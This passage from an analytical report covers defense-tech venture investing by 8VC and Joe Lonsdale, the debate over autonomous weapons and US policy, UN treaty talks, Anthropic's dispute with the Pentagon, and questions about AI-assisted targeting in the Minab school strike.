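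Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) went further, with a headline about Saronic vessels joining "active combat", but the event it described was this rescue. US Central Command confirmed that the Navy had been using Corsairs in the region since late March. Operating in this war zone is a real test of the equipment, but it is not evidence that a Saronic boat has attacked anyone. According to Tech Times, the rescue helped inspire a Senate committee's proposal for a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems.

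### Chaos Industries and smaller holdings

Chaos Industries, also founded in 2022, makes radars for spotting drones and missiles. It synchronizes several small radars so precisely that they can work as a single large radar. Small units are easier to move and hide, and the network can keep working if an enemy destroys one of them.

8VC led early investment in Chaos, and other firms led the larger rounds that followed. In November 2025 Chaos announced a $510 million round, led by Valor Equity Partners, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. The round brought its total funding to about $1 billion in roughly three years.

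8VC's smaller defense holdings include Terra Industries, an African company listed in its portfolio, and Overland AI, a Seattle company that makes software for driverless military ground vehicles. Overland AI announced in early 2025 that 8VC had led its $32 million Series A.

### Does a defense company need $1 billion?

In a 2022 podcast excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *How the geometry of investing in defense startups is different*, 8VC partner Alex Moore said that a defense company needs at least $1 billion before it can go public. A business-software startup can raise $2 million for a prototype, $10 million once it has some revenue and $30 million to grow. A defense startup needs more because, once it has a working prototype, it has to wait, often for two or three years, until the military can get the product into its budget, a gap investors call the valley of death. During that time it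 has to pay engineers, lobbyists and export-license specialists.

Moore concluded that venture capital firms should combine to put very large sums into a few companies instead of competing. He gave 8VC's holdings as an example: "We have $100 million in Anduril, $100 million in Epirus". He was probably referring to the money invested rather than the value of the stakes, because he contrasted them with companies where 8VC had "put a few million in". If so, 8VC had supplied about a third of what Epirus had raised by then.

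The companies' funding fits his argument fairly well. Saronic has raised more than $2.3 billion in its last two rounds alone, Chaos has raised about $1 billion, and Anduril has raised more than ten times Moore's figure. Epirus had raised a little over half that figure by March 2025, seven years after its founding. The three Army and Marine Corps contracts described above total about $121 million, so investors have clearly been paying for much of Epirus's development.

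But Moore's claim was about what a company needs before it can list, and none of the four has listed. Their funding shows how much investors are willing to supply, not how much a company needs. Investors who believe that a defense company needs $1 billion will tend to give it that much, and a company with that much private money can put off listing for years. Moore's firm, which has a $1.5 billion fund, also has an interest in believing that small investments fail. AeroVironment counts against his claim, because it listed in 2007 after raising far less than $1 billion. Moore could answer that it had grown slowly since 1971, and that no venture capital fund could wait that long. So his figure is probably a fair estimate for a hardware company trying to become a prime contractor within a decade, but too high as a general rule.

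Startups in defense, national security and law enforcement raised $1.6 billion in 2020 and $9.6 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures cited by Tech Times. They raised more than $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026. Anduril, Saronic and the drone-software company Shield AI together raised $8.75 billion in 2026, about 60% of the five-month total.

Sales have not kept pace with investment. The 15 highest-valued defense startups receive less than 1% of the more than $400 billion the Pentagon spends on contracts each year. One percent is a little over $4 billion, and investors put more than three times that into the sector in five months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the startups, because the Pentagon's total includes fuel, healthcare and the upkeep of old ships, which they do not sell. Even so, most of the orders investors are counting on do not exist yet. Early investors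 will do very well if the orders come, but if they come slowly, the companies will need more private money, and some will not get it.

Moore proposed that military buyers who find a cheaper product should be able to move the savings into a shared fund for new technology, instead of having to spend each sum on the item Congress assigned it to. This might well save taxpayers money and would help nearly every defense company he has invested in, but it would give Congress less control over what the military buys.

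### The Forbes story about two employees

Forbes reported in August 2024 that 8VC employed Jack Moshkovich and Denis Aven, whose fathers, Vadim Moshkovich and Petr Aven, are Russian businessmen under Western sanctions. The report drew attention because a venture capital firm's staff can learn a lot about the companies it funds, including their finances, products and customers. The story was about family ties and the sensitivity of 8VC's defense work, and did not accuse the firm of breaking sanctions or either son of passing anything to Russia.

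Lonsdale replied on X that he wanted to keep working with talented people of all backgrounds, including Russians and Chinese, without "demonizing people for imagined things they didn't do". He added, "We haven't taken any money from their fathers or their fathers’ friends". He is right that nobody should lose a job over a father's conduct. But his statement about money does not settle the question of access, which a defense investor could answer by explaining which employees can see sensitive company information and who checks. Lonsdale's reply did not explain either.

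## The debate over autonomous weapons and AI in war

People who argue about military AI often confuse autonomous weapons with software that helps people choose targets. An autonomous weapon might fly to an area, compare its camera footage with images of Russian tanks and attack when it finds a match. Decision-support software informs people's decisions but does not carry out attacks itself. The Pentagon's best-known example is Maven, which Palantir supplies. It combines classified reports, open sources and data on enemy forces on one screen and can recommend a course of action, but an officer decides what to do.

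Autonomous weapons predate the current debate by decades. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's last rewrite of its policy on them, said that about 40 militaries have had such weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. If too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks targets and fires at them.

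AI lets weapons recognize targets by sight. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot, so some drones can now fly the last kilometer on their own, using a stored library of permitted targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

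Most of the directive is about process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The military must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals. They include weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at equipment such as missiles, and non-lethal systems that disable equipment without physically striking it. Epirus's microwave weapon probably qualifies for the last exemption when it targets only drones, so a version that chose which drones to attack might not need the approvals. Anduril's Bolt-M drone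 is exempt as long as the operator picks the target. If Anduril added a mode that let the drone pick its own target, the Pentagon would have to review it as a new autonomous weapon, even if only the software had changed.

The directive does not ban any particular weapon, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) on the day the revised version came out. He also told Schneider that the directive is not what keeps people involved in battlefield decisions. That depends on separate Pentagon rules and on the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain. The directive also doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, such as Maven, which therefore appears to fall outside the senior review, however heavily commanders rely on it.

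In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on September 3. By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force.

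### The UN talks

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

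Russia did the most to prevent a stronger result. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. China was reportedly open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. China's position is mildly encouraging, but it would give up little by supporting a treaty that Russia is sure to block.

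Some of the reluctant countries argued that the existing law of war is enough. That law already covers every weapon, but there is no agreed statement of how much control a commander must keep over a weapon that chooses its own targets.

In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, before the UN's experts are due to report.

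### The case for autonomous weapons

Joe Lonsdale made much of his case on a panel about China and AI, which the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025) transcribes. He said a 180-foot crewless ship can now carry as many weapons as a destroyer more than 400 feet long. He argued that a destroyer with a crew of 500 will often have to run when a battle starts, because everyone aboard could die if it stayed, while several crewless ships with the same weapons could keep fighting.

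This argument is about deterrence as well as saving sailors. An enemy has more reason to fear ships that will stay and fight, especially if there are many and sinking one changes little. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the same panel that cheap drones mostly favor the defender. Traditionally, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength, but he suggested that with drones on both sides it could be 20 or even 100 times.

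Lonsdale has a financial interest in this debate, since 8VC helped start Saronic, which builds crewless vessels. He also backed defense companies when doing so was unpopular. He told the panel that after he invested in Anduril's first round, people messaged him to call him evil and say they would never work with him again.

He argues that America should not restrict itself too tightly on AI weapons when facing China. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley is debating if AI weapons should be allowed to decide to kill* (2024) describes a hypothetical he put to policymakers, in which China has embraced AI weapons while an American must press a button for every shot. He warned that a rigid rule could lose the battle. In the same article, Anduril's Palmer Luckey asks where the moral high ground is in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank.

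Luckey's question is useful because it compares autonomous weapons with real alternatives rather than with perfect human judgment. But most countries have banned anti-personnel mines because they explode no matter who steps on them, so showing that an autonomous weapon is better than a landmine does little to justify it.

Lonsdale's hypothetical is most convincing for defense. Nobody can press a button for each of 50 incoming missiles, and the directive already allows for such cases. It is less convincing for attacks on targets that will still be there in ten minutes. Paparo made a similar distinction, telling the panel that more defensive tasks should rely more on machines and that humans should keep control of offensive operations.

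A treaty might remove the need to match China, but checking compliance would be very hard. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a human decision may depend on a software setting that its owner can change overnight.

### Objections and replies

The most immediate worry is that these weapons will hit the wrong targets. Suppose a drone's software recognizes 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, it would target about 10 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so about half its targets would be wrong. The share of wrong targets therefore depends on where a commander sends the weapon as well as on how good the software is. Real equipment has failed too, including Anduril's attack drone in Ukraine.

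Horowitz replies that autonomous weapons should be compared with people. He argues that a machine is the better weapon if it hits the intended target more often than a tired 18-year-old, and that commanders have every reason to insist on reliability when their own lives depend on it. I find this persuasive for tanks in open country, where the military can collect good test data.

The reply is weaker when an enemy disguises its vehicles or parks them among civilian ones. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that even good test results don't show what an enemy will do.

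Scharre worries more about a war that escalates faster than people can follow. Trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another within milliseconds. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but two armies have no similar way to pause the fighting. If one side's machines make decisions quickly, even bad ones, the other side will feel pressure to automate as well.

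He gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. An automated system might not have checked whether the attack made sense.

Horowitz is less worried, because militaries are cautious and a person would still have to launch any swarm of drones. That addresses the fear of one swarm going wrong, but not Scharre's fear that two sides' systems could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other, even if each works as designed. But Scharre's main evidence for this risk is an analogy with stock markets, and he thinks warfare at that speed may be several decades away.

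*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes wars politically easier to start, because fewer of a country's own soldiers would die. This objection would hold even if the weapons never missed. A government fighting a weak opponent would face less anger at home. Between strong opponents, small clashes would become more likely, and any of them could escalate.

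This argument starts from the same premise as Lonsdale's case for crewless ships. If a navy will stay and fight because it has no sailors to lose, it may also be more willing to start a war. The best reply is that defenders gain too, and that a country shouldn't risk its soldiers' lives just to keep its politicians careful. Which effect is larger probably depends on who has the weapons. Paparo's point that drones favor defenders is reassuring for a country facing invasion, but less so for a weak country with few drones.

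The final question is who answers for a mistake. In September 2026, Lonsdale said that autonomous weapons are the future of warfare but that accountability must stay with military leaders. "There's always a person responsible", he said, meaning whoever studied and approved the system (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). Horowitz agrees that the law requires a responsible human, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or a drone.

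This is right as a statement of the law. In practice, one officer may approve a weapon, another may launch it and a company may have trained its software, and each can blame the others. Lonsdale also said that outsiders find it easy to judge when they are not in "the fog of war". That is fair to soldiers, but accountability means little unless someone outside the operation can judge what happened.

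### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In negotiations with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The talks broke down, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation meant that other defense contractors might have to stop using Anthropic's products.

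Luckey supported the decision and would have gone further. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, he argued that if every supplier set its own conditions, officers planning an operation would have to check it against five companies' rules. He wanted the chain of command, not a company, to be responsible for the use of force.

More than 30 former officials, retired officers, business leaders and advocates opposed the designation in an open letter to Congress, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The signers, who included former CIA director Michael Hayden and two former Navy secretaries, warned that companies would learn to fear retaliation for declining the government's terms. But they did not want Anthropic to set the limits either, and asked Congress to do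 it.

Luckey is right that a patchwork of private rules would be a poor way to run a military. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does little to justify treating an American company as a security threat. The Pentagon's conduct also weakens its case. It kept using Claude within Anthropic's terms during a six-month phaseout and offered extensions. OpenAI signed a deal that it says contains the same safeguards.

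The disagreement over weapons may have been smaller than it looked. Horowitz said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not asking for weapons run by large language models like Claude. Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle but thought its own technology was not ready for them, and Horowitz agreed that it was not.

The courts have split over Anthropic's designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That reasoning could apply to almost any company that keeps updating the AI it sells. In October,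 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

For now, the president and the Pentagon have more power than either suppliers or Congress. NSPM-11 calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. It also directs agencies to drop companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A supplier can still decline to sell, or bargain for terms as OpenAI did. Congress has been slower to act, although a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

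Lonsdale, a small investor in Anthropic, said at an event in September that he was proud to be one, but he called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous". The heads of both companies had just called for slower development of the most advanced AI, warning that it could threaten humanity's existence. Lonsdale argued that such warnings, and money for groups that want stricter regulation, could let a few large companies write the rules and shut out competitors.

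His Anthropic stake makes the criticism more credible, since he would profit if the company did entrench itself. But 8VC also owns shares in many smaller companies that stricter rules could hurt. And his argument is about who gains from the warnings, which doesn't tell us whether they are true. On the Reagan panel he had himself warned about AI, calling it "very scary" that friends of his could break into almost anything with the latest AI agents.

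### Maven and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is the hardest test so far of software that helps people choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. Bot Mutiny, relying on the Guardian, reports that the military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

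These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some strikes long before. If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target at the first day's pace, and would have three minutes at 1,000 decisions an hour. A person could still approve every strike, but would have little time to check whether a building's use had changed since it was last photographed.

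One strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 175 children and teachers, while Newsweek put the number of children killed at about 120. Brock reports that a preliminary US military investigation found that American forces were likely responsible and pointed to outdated intelligence. Press accounts citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence its software was at fault.

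8VC has ties to Palantir through Lonsdale and Alex Moore, but it does not run the company, and those ties do not make it responsible for how Maven works or how the military used it.

Horowitz had told Schneider in an interview that he worried less about drones than about automation bias, the habit of trusting software more than its reliability justifies, particularly among senior leaders who know little about AI. Minab may be an example. But old intelligence and incorrect records can also mislead officers who use no AI.

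The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. It remains unclear whether Maven recommended the school as a target, whether anyone checked the intelligence behind it, and how long the person who approved the strike had to decide. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.
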